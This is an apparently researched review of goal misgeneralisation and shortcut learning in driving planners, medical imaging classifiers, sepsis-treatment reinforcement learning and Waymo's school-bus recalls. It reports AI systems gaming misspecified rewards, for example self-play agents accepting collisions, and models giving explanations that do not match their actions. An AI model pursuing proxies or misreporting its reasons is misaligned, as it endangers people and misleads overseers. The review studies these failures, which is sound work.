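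A closed-loop test can still favour copying if the destination is where the recorded driver was already heading. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark from 3,888 scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real traffic recordings. They kept the first second of each scene, then searched the road map for other destinations the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which gave about 9,096 cases. A planner that extrapolates from the car's past motion should do well on the original scenes and badly on the new ones.

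Their imitation planner reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the new cases. Most of that drop is weak evidence about copying, because the planner followed the path it rated most probable and ignored the new destination. For a fairer comparison, they had it choose the one of its six candidate paths that ended nearest the destination. It then succeeded in 31% of cases, and in 45% it did not arrive, crash or leave the road. This suggests that the planner often had no suitable path to choose. But some of the new destinations were probably harder to reach, for example because they required starting a turn at a speed the driver had chosen for going straight on.

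### What a reward in simulation leaves out

Reinforcement learning doesn't copy drivers, but its reward covers only what the developers thought to include and the simulator can represent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes agents meant to serve as simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. They learned through self-play, in which copies of one policy control up to 64 vehicles in a scene. Each agent received 1 point for getting within two metres of its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

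The agents reached their goals 99.81% of the time in 10,000 unseen scenes, with 0.44% colliding and 0.31% leaving the road. These averages include vehicles that only had to stay put. About 9% of scenes contained at least one failure. The reward had no term for courtesy or right of way, and the simulation left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. If such an agent ran a real red light, that would be a capability failure, because none of its inputs represents traffic lights.

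The reward can also favour a collision over safe driving. An agent that hits another car once and then reaches its goal ends with 0.25 points, while one that waits safely and runs out of time gets none. A preference for the first outcome would come from a misspecified objective. The low collision rate shows that agents rarely did this, but Cornelisse and colleagues observed that agents with distant goals tried to squeeze past others within the nine-second limit, and that such scenes had more collisions.

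Fewer than 2% of vehicles in the data made a U-turn or reversed. When the researchers placed goals behind 27 agents in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes restored it to 100%, whereas the original training took 24 hours. This resembles the quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, although success on the same 13 scenes could partly be memorisation. Calling the failure goal misgeneralisation would also require evidence that the agents were competently pursuing another goal, such as driving forward, which the experiment did not test.

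Simulated traffic can itself create a proxy. Suppose every simulated driver brakes when a car pulls out. A policy that forces its way into junctions would then score as well as one that waits for a gap, or better if the reward favours speed. A real driver looking at a phone would distinguish the two policies, because that driver might not brake. Self-play could encourage forcing, because each agent meets only drivers that behave as it does. This is an inference from how the training works. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test it, though they acknowledge that their agents may not resemble real road users.

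Other simulated traffic has the opposite fault. Cornelisse and colleagues report that leading imitation-based traffic models collide in 5–6% of scenes, which could teach a car to be needlessly cautious. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the recorded drivers' paths among cars controlled by a standard car-following formula, collisions rose from 0.1% to 17.6% of scenes. A path that was safe among the original traffic can therefore be unsafe among its simulated replacement, although the formula does not necessarily drive badly, since the replayed drivers could not react.

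### Models that explain their driving

Developers train vision-language models on large collections of images and text before training them on driving data. The argument for using them is that this earlier data shows pedestrians and fallen trees in many settings, so a coincidence in the driving logs should influence the models less. Many can also write out their reasoning before choosing an action, and Oh and Lee cite several projects that report better driving as a result.

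Some evidence supports this view. Broad pretraining works well in robotics, where Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6% on simulated robot-arm tasks with prompting alone. In Tang and colleagues' comparison of driving models, DriveMoE, a vision-language model that outputs driving actions, completed 48.64% of Bench2Drive routes, against 16.91% for the camera-based planner VAD. But Huang and colleagues' planner, which has no language model, also completed 48.64%, so DriveMoE's lead is hard to attribute to language pretraining.

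Oh and Lee tested whether written reasoning affects a model's actions by training five open models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, on videos of road accidents. The models chose whether to stop, slow down or maintain speed. One version of each model first wrote a counterfactual explanation, which described how the accident would not have happened without its cause, and the other version did not.

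The reasoning did change the actions, mostly by making the models more cautious. On videos without an accident, one model wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the reasoning step and 25% without it. The researchers then hid parts of the accident videos. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause of the accident was hidden. With reasoning, the same model changed 52% of its decisions when the cause was hidden, 55% when irrelevant objects were hidden and 52% when parts of the background were.

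This is good evidence that the explanations did not make these models attend to the cause of the danger. But the decisions were so unstable that the test could easily miss a weak effect. One of the other models responded slightly more to the cause (45%, against 40% for irrelevant objects and 42% for background). The results also cover only small open models, and the largest current models may behave differently.

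A driving model can appear to reason better on an open-loop test because it is more cautious. Most recorded paths are nearly straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error. Oh and Lee examined recorded drives in which the driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. A model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned a movement of that size in 6% of these cases, compared with 18% for a model trained without it.

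Oh and Lee also cite CausalDriveBench, which found that how accurately models answered causal questions was uncorrelated with how accurately they predicted paths. A model that explains a scene correctly may therefore still plan badly, although path accuracy is a doubtful measure of driving. Conversely, in one scene that Tang and colleagues show, the vision-language model Senna responded safely when a car cut in, but attributed its action to a clearance problem at an overpass that did not exist.

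### Proposed remedies

The gains below come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Remedy | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out past positions | Distance driven rose from 145 to 269 | de Haan and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues |
| Train attention on drivers' gaze | Driving score rose by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones | Banayeeanzade and colleagues |
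| Causal intervention | Bench2Drive success rose from 14.2% to 19.4% | Tang and colleagues |
| Train on lanes and predicted traffic as well as drivers' paths | Bench2Drive success rose from 15.0% to 48.6% | Huang and colleagues |
| Add closed-loop reinforcement learning | Success with new destinations rose from 31% to 50% | Zhou and colleagues |

Leaving out the history is the simplest remedy, but it discards useful information about how the scene is changing. A milder version hides past positions in only half of the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to predict speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. De Haan and colleagues propose training one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, then finding the right subset by asking an expert or by letting the network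 act. Letting the network act should be done in a simulator, because some versions could fail to brake on a real road.

For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a model to focus on the same parts of the image. This could stop a model from relying on a brake light that drivers never look at. They acknowledge that it does not address the copycat problem. They also trained only one model per method, and Codevilla and colleagues found that results can vary considerably between training runs.

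Tang and colleagues' method groups the training data into typical contexts and subtracts the part of the model's internal signal that the context alone predicts. This is meant to stop the model from, for example, slowing at every junction because other cars usually brake there. With the speed input set to zero, their model's path error was 4.80 metres, compared with 6.94 for VAD-tiny. But its error with normal input was also lower, at 0.54 metres, and zeroing the speed increased the error about ninefold in both models. The method made the planner more accurate but did not clearly make it less dependent on the speed input.

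Huang and colleagues' planner learns to follow the centre of a lane and avoid the predicted positions of other vehicles. It uses the recorded driver's path to choose the lane, and as a substitute where no centreline is close enough. Its success rate was much higher than VAD's, but its comfort score was 12, compared with 46 for VAD. The centreline could itself become a proxy, because it is nearly always the right place to drive unless roadworks block the lane.

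Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to give their planner practice at reaching its destination. The share of cases in which it got stuck fell from 45% to 1%, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and off-road driving rose from 9% to 27%. In a separate comparison, making the penalties for collisions and off-road driving five times as large reduced off-road driving from 26.8% to 23.9% but increased collisions from 23.0% to 27.3%.

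## How medical datasets and simulated patients teach clinical models proxies

A hospital archive, like a driving log, records both what skilled people did and what they were responding to. Doctors decide who gets an X-ray, which machine to use and whether to start treatment beforehand, and each decision leaves traces in the data that help predict the diagnosis. A clinical model can learn from those traces, just as a driving model can learn from a brake light.

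### How an archive creates the correlation

Doctors use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so portable X-rays tend to come from sicker people. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), most of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were portable X-rays. A model trained on a mix of portable and ordinary images can use the look of a portable scan as evidence of disease. Treatment can have a similar effect. If doctors X-ray a patient repeatedly to check on a chest drain, that patient contributes several images with a drain and perhaps one without.

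Developers can also create a correlation when they combine datasets. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that many early COVID-19 models took their uninfected images from a public database of children aged 1 to 5 in Guangzhou. The infected patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

Cleaning the data can remove the cases that would distinguish a proxy from the intended objective. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, dropped records marked "suboptimal study" or "exclude" from a Spanish collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, left out X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Both exclusions are ordinary research practice, but hospitals still need readings of poor images, and patients who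 cannot stand for an X-ray are often very ill.

Labels also reflect doctors' reporting habits. Software usually extracts them from radiologists' written reports, which often leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's care. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) report in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that, in a collection of bone X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the "abnormal" label covered 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner (2021) notes in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that networks tolerate random label errors fairly well, but that errors do more harm when they depend on what the image shows, as these do.

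### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most other regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source.

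The main measure here is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A pneumonia model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image had an AUC of 0.861, because pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images. If we pair a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it from the pooled test images, in nearly three quarters of pairs the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. In about a quarter of pairs, both are from the same hospital, so the rule does no better than chance and ranks half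 correctly. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86.

The pneumonia model could still detect pneumonia, but it had also learned to recognise the hospital. On Mount Sinai data alone, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was 0.805, almost the same as the 0.802 of a model trained only there. This is a weaker failure than the CoinRun agent's because the model learned the disease as well as the proxy. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms it is a structural failure, because knowing the hospital improves predictions on the pooled data.

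To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
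| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the lowest score at the two training hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. A developer relying on the ordinary test would have picked the model that did worst elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column is large and hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital as a clue.

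Training a model for a single hospital does not necessarily avoid this. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a portable scan from Mount Sinai was taken on an inpatient ward or in the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

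### Two collections, one for each answer

Developers of COVID-19 models often took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this worst-case confounding. Methods that teach a model to ignore the source don't work here, because a model that ignored every difference between the sources would also ignore the disease.

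DeGrave and colleagues built one dataset in the common way, from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second from two collections in the same region of Spain, expecting fewer differences between its sources. Models trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. Their lead over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, fell by roughly half, although the department's announcement says that accuracy itself fell by half.

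The researchers considered other explanations for the drop, but simpler networks showed it too. The positive labels in the Spanish data came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients might have had normal-looking lungs. However, the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

They also edited individual images. Replacing the left-right marker on one negative image with the marker from a positive one raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that editing alone was very unlikely to cause such a large change. But the positive image still got a probability of about 99% after it received the negative marker. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top raised the estimate from about 1 in 76,000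 to about 1 in 120, a big change in odds but not enough to change the diagnosis. The models evidently combined many clues, so no single one explains their behaviour.

Some clues could still work at another hospital, so a test there might not reveal that a model relies on them. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, even in images from new sources. In both datasets, patient positioning also differed in a similar way between positive and negative images. The researchers infer, plausibly, that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from these clues.

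This failure occurred in the laboratory. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent", though at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for purposes that remain unclear.

### Skin markings and chest drains

Surgeons mark suspicious moles with violet ink before removing them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier that regulators had already approved for sale in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, so differences between patients could not explain a change in score. Of 107 harmless moles, the classifier flagged 17 as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the classifier flagged 3.

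The ink raised the melanoma scores, but the classifier could still tell most melanomas from harmless moles. Its AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, and it caught all 23 melanomas in the marked images. The classifier seems to be strongly biased towards "melanoma" when ink is present, but not to rely on ink alone. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas than on harmless moles in the training data, but they did not show this.

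In a follow-up study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues found that scale bars, the small rulers some cameras add to a picture, caused similar trouble for a market-approved classifier. Four of the bars reduced the share of harmless moles it cleared to between 0% and 43.9%, according to the abstract in Physician's Weekly. One of them also lowered the AUC to 0.520, meaning the classifier ranked moles barely better than chance, which is closer to a capability failure than the ink's effect was.

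The NIH's archive of 112,120 chest X-rays resembles the invented chest-drain archive in the earlier sections. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a widely copied model trained on it. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80%. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

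A model that detected only drains would do no better than chance on patients without them, so an AUC of 0.77 means this one also used something else. The gap might instead exist because collapsed lungs without drains are smaller and harder to see, which would make any model do worse on them. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, and that drop can be explained without a shortcut.

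*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that such models use chest drains to predict a collapsed lung. In two collections of X-rays, models gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung to patients with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed. The difficulty of seeing small collapses cannot explain why, among patients without a collapsed lung, those with drains scored higher.

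### Newer models and cues that people cannot see

These classifiers are now old. MedCLIP was trained on a much wider range of images together with the text of medical reports, which might make a model less reliant on shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues tested whether MedCLIP still used them. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Using the NIH images, they trained each probe to detect a collapsed lung from the information available at its depth.

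The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two are hard to compare because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a collapsed lung by drain, whereas the earlier study labelled drains only in patients with a collapsed lung. Comparing patients with drains only to each other would not reveal whether a model added the same amount to the score of every image with a drain, because the order of their scores would stay the same.

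The deeper layers gave more suggestive evidence. From the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks onwards, the probes made more confident predictions for images with drains than for images without them, even among patients whose lungs had not collapsed. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, small, localised objects had affected the later layers in the same way. But confidence here means distance from a probability of 0.5 in either direction, so the result does not show that drains pushed the model towards the wrong diagnosis.

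The drain labels are also doubtful. For patients without a collapsed lung, another model had generated the labels, and it labelled 46% of those images as containing drains. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". The study is therefore reasonable evidence that large-scale pretraining does not remove the problem, but weak evidence of how large the problem is.

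*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general and medical models that accept images and text can score well on average but still fail on particular findings. Labels taken from reports might have caused this result, so the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

Some cues are invisible to the people who check the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee et al., 2021) showed that networks can identify a patient's recorded race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do by eye. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines subtle differences in how machines acquire images, which can reduce performance without triggering the usual checks for unusual data. Hospital records do not include these differences,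 so a team cannot sort its test cases by them.

Even if a network can detect race or sex, a diagnostic model may not use it. Differences in accuracy between groups do not show that it does, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, if men in the test set have drains more often than women, a model that relies on drains will perform differently for the two sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* therefore compares groups of men and women in which the same share have drains, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure* uses the same mix of findings for every demographic group.

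### Learning to treat patients from old records

A model that recommends treatment chooses a series of actions, so it comes closer to the strict definition of goal misgeneralisation than a classifier does. The best-known such model is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about the right balance of the two, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains.

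The AI Clinician learned by reinforcement learning from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, without trying out treatments itself. As *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes, the developers cut each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states. The action was the dose of fluid and vasopressor the doctors gave, and the reward depended on whether the patient survived. The program estimated how often patients in each state survived after each dose, taking later treatment into account, and recommended the dose with the best estimate.

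The reward seems right, since doctors do want patients to survive. The difficulty is that doctors see things that the 750 states leave out. Suppose 200 patients are in the same recorded state, but half of them look much worse at the bedside, and doctors tend to give those the higher dose. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Higher dose | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill (90% survive on either dose) | 20 patients | 80 patients |
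| More ill (60% survive on the higher dose, 50% on the lower) | 80 patients | 20 patients |
| Survivors per 100 | 66 | 82 |

The higher dose is at least as good for everyone, but the lower dose looks much better in the records. A program that relies on them will recommend the lower dose, which less ill patients received. As with Shao and colleagues' gust of wind, more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

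This would be goal misgeneralisation on the behavioural reading, because the program acts as if its goal were to treat everybody like a patient who was going to recover anyway. On the stricter reading it would be a capability failure, because the program's goal is still patient survival and its predictions about the doses are wrong. Ngo and colleagues' distinction between predicting outcomes and scoring them supports the stricter reading. The example shows what could go wrong with such records, but nobody has shown that it happened in the AI Clinician.

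### Judging a treatment policy without treating anyone

Imperial's developers had to evaluate the AI Clinician on old records too. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that patients whose doses were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations survived most often, and that survival fell as the difference grew.

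The result does not show that following the recommendations would save lives. Doctors depart furthest from typical doses when a patient is unusually ill or is not responding, and such patients die more often whatever anyone recommends. In the invented table, too, patients who happened to get the recommended lower dose survived more often, although the recommendation was bad. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a 2020 review, nevertheless took the result to suggest that dosing by these recommendations exceeds "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

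A more formal method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done:

> estimated survival = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i survived and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is a product of ratios, one for each four-hour block. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose divided by the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy would never have given one of the recorded doses, wᵢ is zero.

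Long stays therefore leave very little evidence. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose in 30% of four-hour blocks, independently each time. The chance of ten such choices in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so a test set of several thousand patients would probably contain nobody who received the recommended treatment for 40 hours. Evaluators can let the policy vary its doses a little so that more patients count, but a handful of them may still dominate the result. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, an assumption that fails in the table. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes evaluation as a severe challenge for this line of research.

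Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No patient had received a dose on the system's recommendation, so the claim that it beat doctors can only be an estimate from records.

Later safety work showed that policies with high estimated survival can still treat patients differently, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and checked the AI Clinician against them. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes how the team added penalties for unsafe doses to the reward and retrained the system. The new version made fewer unsafe recommendations than either the original or human doctors,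 and its estimated survival remained high. However, the penalties could cover only hazards that the doctors had thought of.

Survival may also be the wrong objective for some patients. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI Clinician's lead developer, criticises AI for sepsis in general. It argues that for some frail people sepsis is the natural end of life, and that training data which treat every death as a failure push models towards more aggressive care. If the intended goal includes a comfortable death for those patients, a reward for survival alone is misspecified. The paper also points out that past decisions shape recorded outcomes. When doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death appears to confirm their prediction, and a model can learn that such patients are beyond help.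 It is hard to tell which of these patients would have died even with treatment.

Prospective testing has been slow. A first study, described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, ran the system in "shadow mode" on data from current patients in British hospitals, hiding its recommendations from the doctors on duty. Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of cases instead. Their reviews can identify recommendations that look dangerous, but cannot show whether the others would have helped. The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would test whether using the system at the bedside is feasible, in four intensive-care units with an estimated 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. A randomised trial of patients' outcomes would follow. In early 2026, XP2 was still listed in its registry entry as "not yet enrolling".

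The AI Clinician is typical in this respect. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, found that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation. No one has yet observed the AI Clinician fail in this way, so the clinical example closest to the strict definition of goal misgeneralisation is still a hypothesis about what a policy might do.

### Simulated patients

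A model that interviews patients can practise on simulated ones, much as a driving model practises on simulated roads. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) describes how Google did this with AMIE, a language model that takes a medical history by text chat and suggests diagnoses. One language model played a patient from a written case while another played the doctor. A critic commented on the doctor's replies, the doctor tried again, and the improved conversations were used to train the next version.

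The likely proxy is conducting a good interview with a cooperative patient. A simulated patient works from a case description that already contains the relevant facts, and may report them clearly as soon as the doctor asks. Asking the textbook questions and finding out what is wrong then require nearly the same behaviour. They require different behaviour when someone with a dangerous headache forgets to mention that it began suddenly, or misunderstands the question. This is an inference from the training method, and AMIE's developers did not report such a failure.

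AMIE's main evaluation used human actors. In 159 scenarios, specialist doctors rated AMIE above 20 primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Actors are less predictable than a language model, but they too work from a script written with a diagnosis in mind. The doctors were also not used to consulting by text chat, which probably favoured AMIE.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) compared simulated users with real people. In the study, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and were asked to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used any source they liked. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than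 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them. Simulated users did better than real ones, and their results did not predict where real people would fail.

The models clearly had much of the medical knowledge they needed, but their failure despite this does not show that they were pursuing a different goal. Users often left out important details or did not take up a correct suggestion, so part of the failure lay in the conversation between user and model. The study also used volunteers imagining an illness and models from 2024, but it does establish that a good result with simulated users is weak evidence of how a model will perform with real ones.

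### Medical exams with a piece missing

Language models now do very well on medical exam questions. Some tests check whether they rely on shortcuts by removing something a doctor would need. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the diagnosis should choose this option, because the diagnosis is no longer listed. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points across the six models tested.

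Comparing a model's answers to the two versions helps distinguish a shortcut from a gap in knowledge. A model that doesn't know the disease will usually get the original question wrong too. One that answers the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly may have been recognising a familiar answer. But the altered question is also harder, because it requires ruling out every remaining option, and a student who knew the material might also lose marks. The smallest drop came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, so the weakness may be less serious in current models.

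Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from questions meant to test image reading, and leading models still answered many correctly. Some of these answers are legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis. But when the text does not contain enough information and a model still does better than guessing, that suggests a shortcut. The model may have seen the question before, or learned which answers examiners tend to make correct. A high score on the original exam is then weak evidence that the model can read a new patient's scan.

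## What failures on public roads show

Researchers who suspect that a model follows a proxy can rerun it with the chest drain or the brake light removed. After a failure on a public road, outsiders usually have only some video and whatever the company tells its regulator. The most useful public records are accident investigators' findings and the recall reports that American manufacturers must file when they find a safety defect. These records seldom contain enough information to answer all three diagnostic questions: whether the given objective was right, whether the system could have done the right thing, and whether one alternative objective explains its behaviour across cases.

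None of the cases below is an established example of goal misgeneralisation. Most involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which runs a large driverless fleet and files recalls even for software faults it has already fixed. The number of its filings therefore does not show that its cars are worse than other companies'.

| Failure | Most likely description | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses (2025) | Misspecified objective, exposed by faulty prediction | Whether training produced the faulty priority |
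| Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones (2026) | Capability failure in Phoenix, unclear near San Francisco | Which of two stated causes applied to which car |
| Waymo car drives into flood water (2026) | Wrong response to a hazard it had detected | Whether the response was learned, and whether the car could judge depth |
| Waymo cars hit chains and gates (2022–2024) | Capability failure | How often the cars detected the barrier first |
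| Cruise car drags a pedestrian (2023) | Capability failure | Little |
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian (2018) | Capability failure, with a wrong design assumption | Little |

### School buses

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists this as the first known event of its kind. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions.

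Waymo designed its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human, to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the path.

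This is the road failure that looks most like CoinRun. The cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop or begin stopping, and Waymo reports that the failure appeared only with the August release, so the cars were able to wait. Their sensors also continued to monitor for pedestrians as they drove past. Their behaviour served an identifiable aim, which was to keep out of a priority vehicle's way. That aim and the intended goal call for the same behaviour when a city bus is pulling out from its stop, but for different behaviour when a bus has stopped so that children can cross the road.

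However, goal misgeneralisation requires a correct training signal, and nothing in the filing indicates that the aim came from training. Waymo's engineers built the courtesy feature on purpose. If they also decided how much it should count against other rules, the objective was misspecified and the car behaved as designed. Waymo says the new software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying put for a school bus. This change doesn't show whether engineers set the old ranking or the software learned it, because developers can also change a learned priority by retraining.

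Prediction was also at fault. If a waiting car was not really in anyone's way, its software had misread the scene, which is a capability failure. But better prediction alone would not have made the cars safe, because a car that really is blocking a school bus must still wait while the stop arm is out. The ranking was therefore probably wrong before August, and the older predictions had kept it from causing failures. A test of the previous release could have included hundreds of school buses without revealing the problem, since the failures occurred only when the ranking was combined with the new predictions.

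### School buses after the fix

Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. According to The Robot Report, a robotics news site, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five incidents had happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The update reached the fleet in stages, so that complaint alone does not show that updated cars failed.

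The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus in Austin was picking up students, and an empty Waymo car travelling towards it was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

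The courtesy feature isn't needed to explain this, because the car stopped correctly and left only after a human gave it false information. But it left while the lights were flashing and the arms were out in front of it, which raises a question about the design. The car may have learned a proxy. If remote assistants were nearly always right in training and testing, "do what the assistant advises" and "wait until the signals stop" would require the same behaviour, much as following the partner bot did in Shah and colleagues' game. However, a rule written by an engineer would produce the same result, and there is no public evidence that Waymo's cars learned to trust assistants in this way. The NTSB account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

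On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into whether the fix was adequate, after finding that most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six.

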